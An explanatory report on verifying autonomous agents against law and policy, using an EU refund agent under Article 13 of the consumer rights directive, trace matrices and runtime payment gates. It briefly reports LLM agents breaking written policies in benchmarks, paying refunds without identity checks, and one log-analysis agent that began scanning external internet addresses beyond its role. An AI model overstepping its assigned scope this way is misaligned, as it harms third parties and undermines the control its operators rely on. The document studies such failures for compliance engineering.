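# Checking autonomous agents against regulatory and business requirements: traceability, consistency and conformance

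## What is being checked, and against what?

An autonomous agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal with little human involvement in the individual steps. Examples include robots that assist people at home and programs that answer customers, change their bookings or pay them. An organisation that lets an agent act for it has to show that the agent follows the law and the organisation's own policies. The methods for showing this come from software engineering, logic and business process auditing, and most of them predate current AI agents.

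An online shop in the European Union uses an agent to handle refunds. The agent reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and can send money back through a payment service. Article 13 of *Directive 2011/83/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011) requires a trader to repay a customer who withdraws from a distance contract "without undue delay", and at most 14 days after learning of the withdrawal. If the contract is for goods, the trader may withhold the refund until it receives them or the customer supplies proof of sending them, whichever is earlier, unless the trader has offered to collect them. The shop also has its own rule, which is to hold every refund above 500 euros for 20 days from the customer's notice of withdrawal so that staff can review it for fraud.

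Strictly, a directive binds the member states, and the shop's duty comes from the national law that implements it. The difference is small in this case because, according to the European Commission's *About the directive*, member states may not be stricter or more lenient than the directive except where its text allows them to.

### From source text to evidence

Several steps separate Article 13 from a payment that leaves the shop's account, and people can make mistakes at each of them. Someone reads the source text and derives a requirement, a statement of what the agent must, may or must not do. Someone then writes it as a formal rule, in a language with exact semantics, so that a program can analyze it. A part of the agent has to carry out the rule, and tests, proofs or records have to show that it does.

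| | Repayment duty | Fraud hold |
|---|---|---|
| Source text | Article 13, through national law | The shop's fraud policy |
| Requirement | Repay within 14 days of the notice; waiting for the goods or proof of sending is allowed | Pay no refund above 500 euros until 20 days after the notice |
| Formal rule | After `WithdrawalReceived`, `RefundPaid` within 14 days, with an exception for withholding | After `WithdrawalReceived` with `amount > 500`, no `RefundPaid` for 20 days |
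| Agent component | Refund scheduler | Amount check in front of the payment service |
| Evidence | Test results; dated payment records | Test results; log of holds and releases |

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-stage process of this kind. A team specifies what the agent can perceive and do, draws up the requirements with lawyers, users and other affected people, checks the resulting rules for faults, builds the agent, and verifies it. If a stage fails and the team cannot fix the problem by returning to an earlier stage, the agent does not go into service. The paper's running example is a care robot for a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments. One of the robot's rules is "when MealTime then InformUser within 10 minutes unless userOccupied then RemindLater". The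 same pattern of trigger, response, time limit and exception would work equally well for a rule about refunds.

One of the three checks along this chain is whether the links are complete. A trace link is a recorded connection between two items, such as a legal clause and the rule, component or test that addresses it. Article 13 also requires the shop to repay by the same means of payment that the customer used, unless the customer expressly agrees otherwise. If no rule or component addresses that requirement, the agent may well issue store credit, and nobody will notice the gap by reading the existing rules. Following the links from components back to requirements reveals components that no requirement explains. NASA has its engineers record verification results in a matrix that shows whether the product complies with each requirement.

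Another check is whether the rules are consistent, meaning that at least one course of events can satisfy all of them in the circumstances considered. A conflict is a circumstance in which no course of events can satisfy all the rules that apply. This check involves only the rules, so the shop can do it before it has an agent. It should do so, because no agent can obey all the rules when they conflict.

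The remaining check is for conformance, meaning that what the agent can do or has done agrees with the formal rules. A good result is only as useful as the rules themselves, because an agent can conform to a consistent set of rules that leaves out half of Article 13.

### What rules are made of

Article 13 contains most of the forms that a rule can take. An obligation requires an action, such as the trader repaying the customer. A prohibition rules an action out, as the fraud hold does for early payment of large refunds. A permission leaves the choice open, so the trader may wait for the parcel before repaying but breaks no rule by repaying on the first day. A checker still has to account for this permission because it suspends the obligation to repay, and day 14 can pass without a breach while it lasts.

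A deadline makes it possible to detect a broken obligation. Without one, an unpaid refund could still arrive later, so no finite record would prove that the shop had failed to pay.

An exception, or defeater, is a condition under which a rule does not apply or gives way to another duty. Exceptions can have their own exceptions. The right to withhold payment is an exception to the 14-day duty, but it does not apply to traders who have offered to collect the goods. Some exceptions appear far from the rule they affect. Article 16 of the consolidated text on EUR-Lex (2022), the EU's legal database, excludes some classes of purchase from the right of withdrawal, including goods made to the customer's specifications and goods that spoil quickly. The statutory duty to repay on withdrawal therefore never arises for a personalised mug, but an engineer who reads only Article 13 will miss this exception.

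Legal theorists add a further category, the *power*, which is the capacity to change someone's legal position by performing an act. For example, the customer can create the shop's duty to repay by sending a withdrawal notice. Van Binsbergen, Esterhuyse and Müller (2025), in *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language*, include powers in eFLINT, their language for executable legal norms. eFLINT also separates what an agent is able to do from what the norms allow it to do. The payment service will send 900 euros on day 3 if the agent asks for it, even though the fraud hold makes that payment a violation. Preventing the payment would require a further mechanism.

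Testing an agent against such rules means comparing them with its runs. A run is the time-ordered record of events in one execution. A short run of the refund agent might consist of a withdrawal notice on 1 March, a parcel arriving at the warehouse on 6 March and a repayment of 80 euros on 7 March. Every conceivable run either satisfies a given rule or breaks it.

Satisfiability checking searches automatically for a situation in which all the formulas in a set are true. An engineer could ask whether the shop can repay a customer before the parcel arrives without breaking a rule, and the program would return a concrete case, such as the run above with the repayment moved to 3 March. If no such case exists, the search can prove that the formulas cannot all be true together.

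Model checking automatically searches all the states of a model for a run that breaks a property. If it finds one, the engineer gets that run as a counterexample. Calinescu and colleagues describe a design in which the care robot finishes its current task before it responds to an emergency. The tool produced a run in which the robot was fetching ingredients when it detected a person on the floor and called for help five minutes later, although the rule allowed four.

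### Conformance and compliance

Conformance is agreement between an agent's possible or actual runs and a set of formal rules, while compliance is agreement with the law or policy itself. Some writers instead reserve "compliance" for the design of a system and "conformance" for its logs. *Reviewing Uses of Regulatory Compliance Monitoring* (Klessascheck and Pufahl, 2025) found that inconsistent terminology had blurred the difference, and notes that comparing behaviour with a specification is strictly a conformance check even when the aim is to prove compliance.

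The distinction matters because a formal rule is someone's reading of a law, and that reading can be wrong or incomplete. Klessascheck and Pufahl report that the main difficulty with using conformance checks for regulatory purposes is showing that the model of the regulation matches the regulation itself. Suppose the shop's formal rule contains only the 14-day limit. An agent that pays every refund on the evening of day 14 conforms to that rule. But Article 13 also requires repayment without undue delay, and a judge might well ask why a customer whose parcel came back on day 3 had to wait another eleven days.

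Van Binsbergen and colleagues distinguish interpretation, which settles what the legal text means, from qualification, which settles what the facts of a case amount to in law, and from assessment, which applies the interpreted norms to those facts. A machine can do the assessment once people have written down the other two. Interpretation and qualification are subjective, require legal expertise and can end in court. For instance, Article 11 of the directive lets a customer withdraw by any unequivocal statement, so someone must decide whether "I don't think these are for me" qualifies. Until they do, the 14-day period has no start date, and if they decide wrongly, every later calculation will be wrong too, however exact.

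Legislation can reduce the problem. *New EU rules on withdrawing from online contracts*, by De Smedt, explains that online traders have had to provide a clearly labelled withdrawal button since 19 June 2026. A confirmed click leaves a dated event that needs very little interpretation, whereas a vague email still has to be read to decide whether it counts as a withdrawal.

Conformance is also a matter of degree, unlike most legal duties. *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (2025) describes the usual arrangement in process mining, the study of business processes through their event logs. A program compares recorded runs with a model of the prescribed process, lists the deviations, and computes a "fitness", the degree to which a run or a whole log agrees with the rules. The calculation is the same whether the rules come from inside the organisation or from a regulator. A high average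 fitness is not enough for the shop, however, because it owes repayment to each customer separately. The origin of a rule also matters because the shop can change its own fraud policy but not Article 13, which is a good reason for the trace link to record where each rule came from.

Engineers make a related distinction between verification and validation. In NASA's wording, verification answers the question "Was the end product realized right?" and validation the question "Was the right end product realized?" For an agent, verification means checking whether it meets its rules, and validation means checking whether those are the right rules.

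The shop needs both verification and validation because verification can miss a small mistake in how a rule is encoded. For example, a programmer might write the withholding exception as a test that the agent runs only once, on the day the notice arrives. Under this test, the 14-day rule does not apply if the goods are not back and there is no proof of sending. Hardly anyone has sent anything back by that day, so the exception removes the duty to pay nearly every customer, and an agent that pays none of them passes verification. Validation finds the fault quickly, because anyone who knows the purpose of Article 13 and works through one ordinary return will see that the encoded rule never requires a payment.

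### Two kinds of agent

How much verification can establish depends on how the agent makes its decisions. For some agents, engineers write the decision logic explicitly, listing the situations the agent distinguishes and what it does in each. For example, an agent might schedule a payment once it has a withdrawal notice, a returned parcel and an amount below 500 euros on file. Because the situations are discrete and usually not too many, a model checker can check them all. The care robot's designs are diagrams in RoboChart, a robot software notation with formal semantics, and existing tools can translate a verified diagram into code. The proof covers every run of the model, under the model's assumptions about sensors and surroundings.

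Other agents rest on a language model, a neural network that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more of it. These agents act through tool calls, which are requests to outside programs, for example to pay a refund or change a booking. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes how developers commonly give such an agent rules. They put the written policy into the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before any conversation, and leave compliance to the model's reasoning. The network's numerical weights fix the probability of each next fragment of text, so in one sense they specify its behaviour completely. But an engineer has no comparable list of situations to give a model checker, because there are billions of weights and nobody can read from them when the agent will pay a refund.

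Instructions in a prompt are a weak substitute. Yu and colleagues ran a model with 26 billion parameters, without safeguards, on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks with written policies. In the airline tasks, 66.3 per cent of the tool calls that changed something (234 of 353) broke the clauses that the researchers had encoded; in the retail tasks it was 30.8 per cent (188 of 611). Llama-3.3-70B, a larger model, did worse on the airline tasks, at 86.9 per cent. Neither model is strong by the standards of late 2026, so these rates are a poor guide to the best agents now in use. The smaller model's airline figure also falls to 36.8 per cent when the same runs are judged under a more lenient reading of the clause on user confirmation.

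Stronger models also make mistakes. *PolicyGuard* (2026) tested models including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and found errors both in tasks where the agent should have refused a request and in tasks where it should have acted after completing certain steps. In the typical failure, an honest customer asks for a refund and the agent mistakenly pays it without first verifying the customer's identity.

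Testing before release reduces the risk but does not remove it. Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026), in *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, point out that neither adversarial tests nor a review of the prompt guarantees what the agent will do in use. An agent may also drift, meaning its behaviour changes after the check without a deliberate new release, for example because the supplier has altered its underlying model. Kahani and colleagues therefore attach their rules, which cover part of the EU's data protection law, to the events of each run. A runtime monitor is a program outside the agent that checks events against rules while the agent runs, and a gate is a monitor that can stop a tool call before it takes effect.

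A gate is ordinary software with explicit logic, so engineers can model and verify it even when they cannot do the same for the agent behind it. If every payment has to pass through the gate, and the gate receives correct amounts and dates, they can prove that the shop pays no refund above 500 euros before day 20, whatever text the language model produces. They cannot prove in the same way that a customer will have the money by day 14, because the gate can only block payments, not make them.

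## How does a law or a business aim become a requirement on an agent?

Article 13 was written for traders, without a refund agent in mind. Most regulations likewise govern the conduct of people and organisations, and rarely the behaviour of software. To derive a requirement on an agent, an engineer has to find the sentences that impose duties, work out who bears each duty and under what conditions, and then decide how much of each duty falls to the agent.

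### Extracting duties from a legal text

In *Analyzing Regulatory Rules for Privacy and Security Requirements*, Breaux and Antón (2008) extracted the rules on access to medical information from the HIPAA Privacy Rule, the US regulation on the use and disclosure of patients' records.

Their method starts with the definitions. The Privacy Rule places many of its duties on a "covered entity", a term that includes health plans and most care providers. The engineer arranges such terms in a hierarchy, because a group health plan has to obey its own rules, the rules for all health plans and the rules for all covered entities.

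The engineer then goes through the text statement by statement, looking for phrases that mark duties or freedoms. "Must" marks an obligation, "may" a right, "may not" a prohibition, and "is not required to" the absence of a duty. The engineer enters each rule in a table that records who acts, what they do, whether they must or may do it, what information is involved, who receives it and for what purpose. Phrases that begin with words such as "if", "unless" or "who" usually become conditions, and each condition is recorded with the number of the paragraph it came from.

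Under one paragraph, for example, a covered entity that has agreed to a patient's request to restrict the use of some information may not disclose it, except to a care provider who needs it to give the patient emergency treatment. The engineer records a prohibition and a right, and notes in a separate priority table that the right overrides the prohibition.

The engineer leaves cross-references until after a first pass through the whole text, because following each one as it appears would mean jumping to paragraphs that nobody has analysed yet. On a second pass, the engineer copies the conditions from each cited paragraph into the rules that depend on it.

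Two people working together found 300 rules with 1,894 conditions in 55 pages. Extracting the rules took them about 26 hours and setting the priorities about 29. The 58 exceptions produced more than 12,000 priorities between individual rules. The initial passes found 90.3 per cent of the rules and 89.6 per cent of the exceptions that the two people eventually identified, so these percentages don't account for anything they both missed.

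Many of the conditions are hard to automate because they depend on somebody's belief or judgement. Breaux and Antón counted 431 such conditions. Of these, 231 require a legal determination, such as whether the law authorises the recipient to receive reports of child abuse, and only 33 of the 231 refer to a specific law.

### The refund clause as a record

The first paragraph of *Article 13 Obligations of the trader in the event of withdrawal* uses the word "shall" twice and places two obligations on the trader: to repay all payments received, including any delivery costs, and to use the customer's original means of payment. The agent has no legal obligation to the customer. It has a requirement only because the trader has given it this work, and the trader remains responsible if the agent fails.

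The cross-references considerably change the requirement. Article 13 refers to Article 11 for how a customer withdraws. Its second paragraph excludes from the refund the extra delivery cost if the customer chose a method more expensive than the cheapest standard one. *Article 14 Obligations of the consumer in the event of withdrawal* gives the customer up to 14 days to send the goods back, starting from the day they tell the trader they are withdrawing. A customer may therefore post the parcel on the day the refund would otherwise be due. Without the right to withhold payment, the shop would have to repay customers who had not yet sent anything back.

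| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | Article 13(1), first subparagraph, through national law |
| Bearer | The trader; the shop assigns the work to its refund agent |
| Owed to | The consumer who withdraws |
| Duty | Obligation |
| Action | Repay all payments received, including standard delivery |
| Condition | The consumer has withdrawn from the contract under Article 11 |
| Deadline | Without undue delay, and at most 14 days after the trader learns of the withdrawal |
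| Exception | The trader may wait for the goods or proof of sending, whichever is earlier, unless it has offered to collect them |
| Linked rules | Means of payment (13(1)); extra delivery costs (13(2)); return of the goods (14(1)); excluded purchases (16) |

Breaux and Antón's table has no heading for deadlines, so a time limit would go under conditions on the action. Time limits have their own line here because much of the agent's design depends on them.

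Some legal duties do not appear in the text of the law. Breaux, Vail and Antón (2006), in *Towards Regulatory Compliance*, look for them by "balancing" each right with the obligation it implies for the other party. For instance, the customer's right under the directive to withdraw by any unequivocal statement implies that the shop must recognise such a statement when it arrives by email or in a chat. An agent that reads only the withdrawal form does not meet this duty.

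### Refining a business aim

A business aim usually starts with much less detail than a statute. The shop's managers may simply want to lose less money to refund fraud. Goal-oriented requirements engineering is a family of methods for turning such aims into something a system can do.

In KAOS, a method that Axel van Lamsweerde and his colleagues developed in the 1990s, the analyst breaks a goal into subgoals by asking how to achieve it. An AND-refinement lists subgoals that achieve the goal together, while an OR-refinement lists alternatives, any one of which is enough. The analyst continues until they can assign each remaining goal to a single party. A goal assigned to the software is a requirement, while one assigned to a person or an outside system is an expectation, which the analyst can only assume will be met.

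The fraud aim might lead to the goal that staff review every refund above 500 euros before the shop pays it. To meet this goal, the agent has to hold the payment until it receives a reviewer's decision, which is a requirement, and a reviewer has to decide in good time, which is an expectation.

Asking why a rule exists is equally useful. The shop's policy is to hold large refunds for 20 days, but the aim is only to review them, and 20 days is just the time someone allowed for the review. A hold that ends with a decision by day 10 would serve the aim just as well and leave time to pay by day 14. The shop cannot change the deadline in Article 13 this way, because it has no authority to replace the legislator's deadline with another that serves the same purpose.

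The i* framework (pronounced "i-star") focuses on how the parties depend on one another. For instance, the customer depends on the shop for a refund, and the shop depends on the payment service to transfer the money. An i* model can also include softgoals, which are aims such as security that have no sharp test of success. The analyst marks whether each task helps or harms them. Yijun Yu's *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026) applies the framework to agents built on language models. In Yu's model, calling the language model harms security, cost efficiency, reliability and observability, so each of these softgoals needs its own safeguard around the call. Tropos, a later method based on i*, uses actors and goals from the first discussions with users through to the detailed design.

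### The satisfaction argument

Expectations need to be explicit because the requirement may fail without them. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson described the relationship in the 1990s, and engineers commonly write it as

D, S ⊨ R

D is the set of domain assumptions, which are statements about the world around the agent. S is the specification of what the agent does. R is the requirement, which concerns an effect in the world, such as money reaching a customer's account. The symbol ⊨ means "entails", which here means that R is true in every situation where D and S are both true.

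Suppose a customer encloses proof of sending with the withdrawal notice, so that the shop has no right to withhold the refund. The argument might then have these parts:

- **R:** The customer has the money within 14 days of the notice reaching the shop.
- **D1:** Every notice enters the agent's inbox on the day it reaches the shop.
- **D2:** The payment service completes a transfer within 3 days of a request.
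- **S:** The agent requests the transfer within 10 days of the notice entering its inbox.

A notice that reaches the shop on day 0 enters the inbox on day 0. The agent requests the transfer by day 10, and the money arrives by day 13, so R holds.

Suppose the customer sends the notice by post, and the office scans its letters once a week. The letter enters the inbox on day 5, the agent requests the transfer on day 15, and the customer has the money on day 18. The agent has met its specification, and any proof that it does so is still valid, but the shop has missed the deadline because D1 was false. Testing the agent more thoroughly would not have helped. The shop could scan its letters daily or change S. A letter may wait seven days for the weekly scan and the transfer may take three, so the agent would have to act within four days instead of ten.

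D and S must also be consistent with each other. If they contradict each other, no situation makes both true, so they entail every requirement, even an absurd one.

In *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026) represent values such as privacy and autonomy as goals, alongside the goals for what the system does and how it adapts. They refine all of these into tasks, which a program translates into SLEEC, the rule language used for the care robot. Their test case was a network of body sensors that monitors a patient's health. An automated check found a conflict between two rules. When a patient reduced consent from full to partial monitoring while the system was tracking vital signs outdoors, one rule required the system to stop and the other required it to continue.

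The engineer responsible for the system explained that switching off the sensors, which had seemed the obvious answer, would compromise it. In a negotiation session, the engineer and two requirements specialists replaced the restriction on outdoor tracking with rules to anonymise the data and change how the system transmits it.

The case is good evidence that a goal model can reveal such a fact before anyone builds the system, but much weaker evidence that the participants found the right solution. The evidence comes from one case and one session with three people, none of whom took part as a patient, clinician or lawyer. Whether anonymised tracking respects a patient's reduced consent is a legal and ethical question that engineers should not settle alone.

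### Ambiguity and disagreement

Legislators often use vague words on purpose, because the same text has to cover very different organisations. HIPAA requires "reasonable and appropriate" safeguards for health information, and "without undue delay" in Article 13 is just as vague. The delay becomes undue somewhere between a prompt refund on day 2 and a last-minute one on day 14, and the agent needs a specific limit in days.

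Other ambiguities come from ordinary grammar. One provision of the Privacy Rule uses "and" to join eight kinds of information that a covered entity may disclose. Breaux and Antón point out that software has only one case to handle if the entity must disclose all eight together, but 255 combinations if the entity may choose among them. Allowing a choice takes more work to build, but it fits better with another provision that limits disclosure to the minimum necessary.

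Readers may also favour the interpretation that suits them. Breaux and colleagues took a duty to document "any request and agreement to a restriction" to cover only the requests that the covered entity accepts, but it could also cover those the entity refuses. The entity would prefer the first reading because it means less paperwork, and an auditor would prefer the second because it provides more evidence. Missing words cause further trouble. For example, one sentence gives a patient the right "to have a denial reviewed" without specifying by whom. The software used by Breaux and colleagues found 28 missing subjects in the rules from just four sections.

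Article 13 similarly does not specify whether repayment happens when the trader orders the transfer or when the money arrives. The satisfaction argument above used the stricter interpretation. Official guidance can help with such questions, but it changes. The European Commission's *Guidance document on Directive 2011/83/EU on consumer rights* gives practical examples and describes itself as "a living document", to be supplemented in light of experience and case law. An organisation should therefore record which version it relied on.

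Kempe (2024), in *Regulatory Compliance within the Software Industry*, developed a procedure for documenting ambiguities so that lawyers and auditors can review them. A developer marks the unclear passage, classifies the problem as lexical, syntactic, semantic, vague, incomplete or referential (an unclear reference), and explains the choice. The developer then rates from 1 to 5 how much resolving the ambiguity matters to the design. The developer also records whether the drafters may have intended the ambiguity and whether the team can write a specification without more guidance.

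The shop might classify "without undue delay" as vague, probably on purpose, and important to the design, but possible to implement. It should also record the interpretation it chose, such as payment within two working days of receiving the parcel or proof of sending, along with the reasons, the date and who approved it. An auditor can then challenge the decision directly instead of reconstructing it from the agent's code.

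Kempe tested the procedure with eleven graduate students in three groups, using the right to erasure in the EU's data protection law. The participants could identify and explain ambiguities, but they had difficulty understanding the legal text, classifying the problems and merging their individual models. One group did not finish its joint model. The experiment shows that people with a background in software can produce such records, but not that their interpretations would satisfy a court. Kempe also presented the procedure to a focus group of auditors and concluded that the records are evidence of due diligence, though not enough by themselves.

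### Compliance as an argument that can fail

If competent readers can disagree about what a law requires, a logical proof cannot settle whether a design complies with it. Jureta, Siena and colleagues (2018), in *Theory of Regulatory Compliance for Requirements Engineering*, therefore define compliance as a relation that people have to defend by argument. They write it in a form that resembles the satisfaction argument:

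Spec(R), C |∼ L

Spec(R) describes the tasks that meet the system's goals and who carries them out. L is a model of the legal norms, so it is already an interpretation of the legal text. C contains compliance assumptions, which connect the design to the norms. For the shop, one such assumption would be that paying within two working days of proof of sending counts as paying without undue delay.

Unlike ordinary entailment, the weaker relation |∼ allows a new fact to remove a conclusion that already follows. The conclusion holds only while there is an argument for it and none for its opposite. The procedure for checking this starts with a claim of compliance, adds every objection to it, and then adds every reply to those objections. An attack on an argument can deny its conclusion or one of its premises. An argument stands if nothing attacks it or if every attack on it fails.

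For example, a consumer group might object that the shop's two days start only when a clerk registers the proof of sending, and that clerks take a week to do so. The shop could answer with records of same-day registration, and its claim would stand again. If the records supported the objection, the shop would have to change its design, its assumptions or its interpretation of the law. Logical proof is still useful here, because a program can check the design against L and C once people have agreed on them.

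The obvious weakness is that a claim can survive because nobody has challenged it. Jureta and colleagues predict that verification will be shallow without people to raise objections. They illustrate their theory with a single real case, which is not enough to test this prediction, but the prediction seems plausible. For example, a shop that checks its refund rules only with its own engineers is unlikely to hear customers' objections.

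### Requirements for agents built on language models

Goal-oriented methods such as KAOS and Tropos assume that engineers design the agent's reasoning. Cannavale, Della Porta and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Requirements for Generative AI Agents*, studied what teams do when a language model supplies the reasoning instead. They interviewed 36 practitioners in Europe, Canada and the United States for 60 to 90 minutes each, and used the transcripts to develop a theory, Behavioral Agent Requirement Discovery (BARD).

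According to the theory, teams discover many of their requirements by repeatedly deciding roughly what the agent is for, building it, evaluating its behaviour, and turning its failures into new requirements. One participant described a log-analysis agent that took its role as an "analyst" too literally and began writing scripts to scan external internet addresses. The participant proposed completely rewriting its system prompt. In many projects the prompt was the main requirements document, though participants disagreed about whether writing it was requirements work or programming. However, one participant with a small, well-defined project had successfully fixed the requirements at the start.

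BARD describes practice but does not establish that the practice is good. Cannavale and colleagues relied on what people told them and did not examine prompts or test suites. Six participants reviewed the theory and confirmed it, but it was based partly on their own interviews. The researchers expect the theory to fit less well in heavily regulated fields, where more requirements exist before development begins.

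The refund agent belongs partly in that category. The 14-day limit can be found without watching the agent work, and observation is more useful for finding out which messages it fails to recognise as withdrawals. How some teams decide that an agent is good enough is also a problem. One participant spoke of reaching a threshold "acceptable for the client", but an agent can have the client's approval, or a high average fitness, and still pay some customers' refunds late.

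Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, want teams to settle more in advance. The boundary separates the decisions an agent may make from those people keep for themselves. They propose two documents, one of which, the Agency Justification Record, explains why the task needs an agent and includes a measurable advantage over simpler software. In one of their examples, an agent that coordinates hospital discharges must cut delays by at least 20 per cent over 90 patient episodes. In the other, code review does not justify an agent because the task is predictable enough for a simpler system.

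If the team decides to use an agent, an Agentic Delegation Policy sets out the agent's purpose, authority, use of information, coordination with others, safeguards and arrangements for change. It divides actions into those the agent may take alone, those it may only propose for human approval, and those it may never take. The policy might let the refund agent pay small refunds alone and propose large ones, but never change the account that receives the money. If a large refund needs approval, the reviewer's response time becomes another domain assumption, because the shop could miss its deadline while the reviewer is on holiday.

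The proposal is largely untested. Arora and colleagues consulted two senior practitioners and worked through the two examples, but they have not evaluated the documents on a real system. Their list of decisions to write down is sensible, though there is no evidence yet that writing them down in this form makes agents safer.

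## How is each requirement linked to the part of the agent that meets it?

Once the shop has its requirements, it needs to know which part of the refund agent meets each one and be able to show this to someone else. Engineers call this traceability, which *TraceLLM* (Alturayeif, Ahmad and Hassine, 2026) defines as the ability to describe and follow the life of a requirement both forwards and backwards. To trace forwards, the shop starts from Article 13 and looks for the part of the agent that carries it out. An auditor tracing backwards might start from a refund that the agent held for three weeks and look for the rule behind the delay.

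A trace link is much more useful if it also records how the two items relate. SysML, a modelling language that many systems engineers use, has a link type for each of the four most common relations. A requirement *derives* from its source, which may be a clause, a policy or another requirement. A more exact statement *refines* a vaguer one, as "within two working days of proof of sending" refines "without undue delay". A component *satisfies* a requirement, and a test *verifies* that it does. The name "satisfies" can mislead, because engineers usually add this link when they design the component, before they have any evidence that it works.

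### A trace matrix for the refund agent

A trace matrix sets out the links in a table. In this one, a dash marks a missing item.

| Requirement | Source (derives) | Component (satisfies) | Test (verifies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1: Repay within 14 days, unless the shop may withhold payment | Article 13(1) and (3) | Refund scheduler | T1: proof of sending comes with the notice; T2: parcel arrives on day 6 |
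| R2: Repay by the customer's original means of payment | Article 13(1) | – | – |
| R3: Leave the extra cost of express delivery out of the refund | Article 13(2) and the shop's refund policy | Refund calculator | – |
| R4: Recognise a withdrawal in the customer's own words | Article 11 | Prompt passage on withdrawals | T3: 200 sample messages |
| R5: Hold refunds above 500 euros for 20 days | Fraud policy | Payment gate | T4: request to pay 900 euros on day 3 |
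| – | – | Voucher tool | – |

The shop can see that no component satisfies R2. R3 has a component, the calculator, but no test, so even if the calculator is correct, the shop has no evidence of that to show an auditor.

The voucher tool in the last row has the opposite problem, since it isn't linked to any requirement. In ordinary software, such a component may do no harm if nothing calls it, but a language model can call any tool that the shop has connected. Because of the gap at R2, nothing in the design stops the agent from using the voucher tool to issue store credit instead of a refund.

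The matrix also helps when a clause changes. Suppose the legislator shortened the 14-day limit to 10 days. The matrix links Article 13(1) to R1, and R1 to the scheduler and its two tests. Since the payment service may take three days, the scheduler would have to request each transfer within seven days instead of ten. The refund calculator would not need to change.

Impact analysis finds only what someone has linked. The matrix omits the three days the payment service takes, although R1 depends on them, and a slower service would break R1 even if the law did not change. The shop should therefore link its domain assumptions to requirements. It should also link its recorded interpretations, because new guidance or a court ruling can change the meaning of a clause without changing its wording. Coarse links cause extra work. Article 13(1) is the source of both R1 and R2, so a change to the deadline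 would also make someone check the means of payment. Linking each requirement to the exact sentence would avoid this.

A requirement can have a full row and still not be sensible. R1 and R5 both have a source, a component and a test, but the agent cannot always obey both when a customer is owed 900 euros. The shop has to compare the rules themselves to find this conflict.

### What a link can point to inside the agent

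In ordinary software, a *satisfies* link usually points to code. An agent built on a language model also has some ordinary code, such as the refund scheduler, but the model determines much of the agent's behaviour, so the shop has to look for other things to link to.

A rule in the payment gate is a good target for R5 because engineers can read and verify it, but it is not useful for R1, which requires the agent to make a payment.

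A tool definition, which describes what a tool does and which inputs it takes for the language model, can be nearly as strong. Suppose the refund tool takes only an order number and an amount, and the payment service always returns money to the card or account that paid for the order. The agent then cannot choose another destination. If the shop also removes the voucher tool, it can link R2 to the refund tool's definition and to the payment service's settings.

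That works only for tools the shop knows about. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes agents that select tools while running, from registries or addresses that were unknown when the provider assessed the system. No matrix can list such tools in advance. Platforms that let customers plug in their own tools have a similar problem, because each new connection gives the agent privileges that somebody has to limit and monitor.

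A link to a passage in the prompt is much weaker. It shows that the shop gave the model an instruction, but not that the model follows it. The agents that Yu and colleagues tested often broke their written policies. The effect of a passage also depends on the text around it. If someone adds "be generous to loyal customers" elsewhere in the prompt, the agent may treat withdrawals differently even though the linked passage hasn't changed. It would be more honest to label such a link *instructs*, and to accept it only alongside a test or a gate rule.

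For R4, that test is T3. Suppose the agent recognises all 200 sample withdrawals. If the samples are typical of real messages, the shop can be 95 per cent confident that the agent misses no more than about 1.5 per cent of withdrawals, because an agent with a higher error rate would recognise all 200 less than one time in twenty. In a shop with 10,000 withdrawals a year, the 14 days could still pass unnoticed for about 150 customers. The result applies only to the versions of the model and prompt that were tested, so the link should name both.

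A log entry is evidence about a single run. If the gate records which version of which rule it applied to each payment, an auditor can trace one delayed refund to R5 and then to the fraud policy. Common agent toolkits do not provide enough for this by themselves. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law*, LangChain, CrewAI and AutoGen all keep some logs, but none produces the records that Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires of high-risk systems.

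The shop normally cannot link a requirement to particular weights in the language model. A programmer can write a 14-day limit in a line of code that others can find and change. Training, however, adjusts billions of weights together, and the same weight may affect answers about refunds, recipes and French grammar. Researchers can sometimes identify patterns inside a network that correspond to a concept, but this does not show that certain weights implement a legal requirement and that nothing else in the network interferes. Many shops also rent their model from a supplier that does not publish the weights. Even if the supplier trained the model specially on refund cases, the shop could link R4 only to the training examples and later tests, which are evidence of what went into the model and what came out.

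### Recovering missing links

Many teams have no traceability matrix, or an outdated one. *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches* (Banerjee, Abualhaija and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers should update the links whenever they change the code, but often postpone or skip this. AI coding agents make the problem worse, because the code they write usually has no links to the requirements or prompts behind it.

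One solution is to record the links while writing the code. *Citation Discipline in Spec-Driven Development* (2026) proposes doing this for individual lines, arguing that an AI developer can't be asked afterwards to explain its decisions. *ReqToCode* (2026) proposes making the links part of the code's structure. This approach suits a new agent, but an organization with an existing agent must recover the links afterwards.

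A recovery program takes pairs of items, such as a requirement and a legal provision, and predicts which pairs are linked. Early programs looked for shared words, which works badly on legal texts because legislators and engineers use different vocabularies. *Classifier or Prompt* (Etezadi, Abualhaija and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the requirement "I want to stop receiving notifications". A person can tell that it concerns the right to withdraw consent under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, but it does not contain the word "consent".

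In 2010, Jane Cleland-Huang and colleagues tested two methods for handling this mismatch, using HIPAA's security provisions and requirements from ten healthcare systems. One method learned from existing trace matrices which words tend to indicate each provision, so it could match a requirement to a provision with different wording. The other rebuilt the search query using related terms collected from the web. The improvements came in provisions linked to many requirements. This limits their usefulness, because engineers are most likely to forget the provisions that are rarely used.

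Researchers usually judge recovery programs by precision, the share of predicted links that are correct, and recall, the share of true links that the program finds. If TP is the number of correct predictions, FP the number of false ones and FN the number of missed links, then

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Many studies combine the two into an F2 score, which gives recall more weight:

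F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

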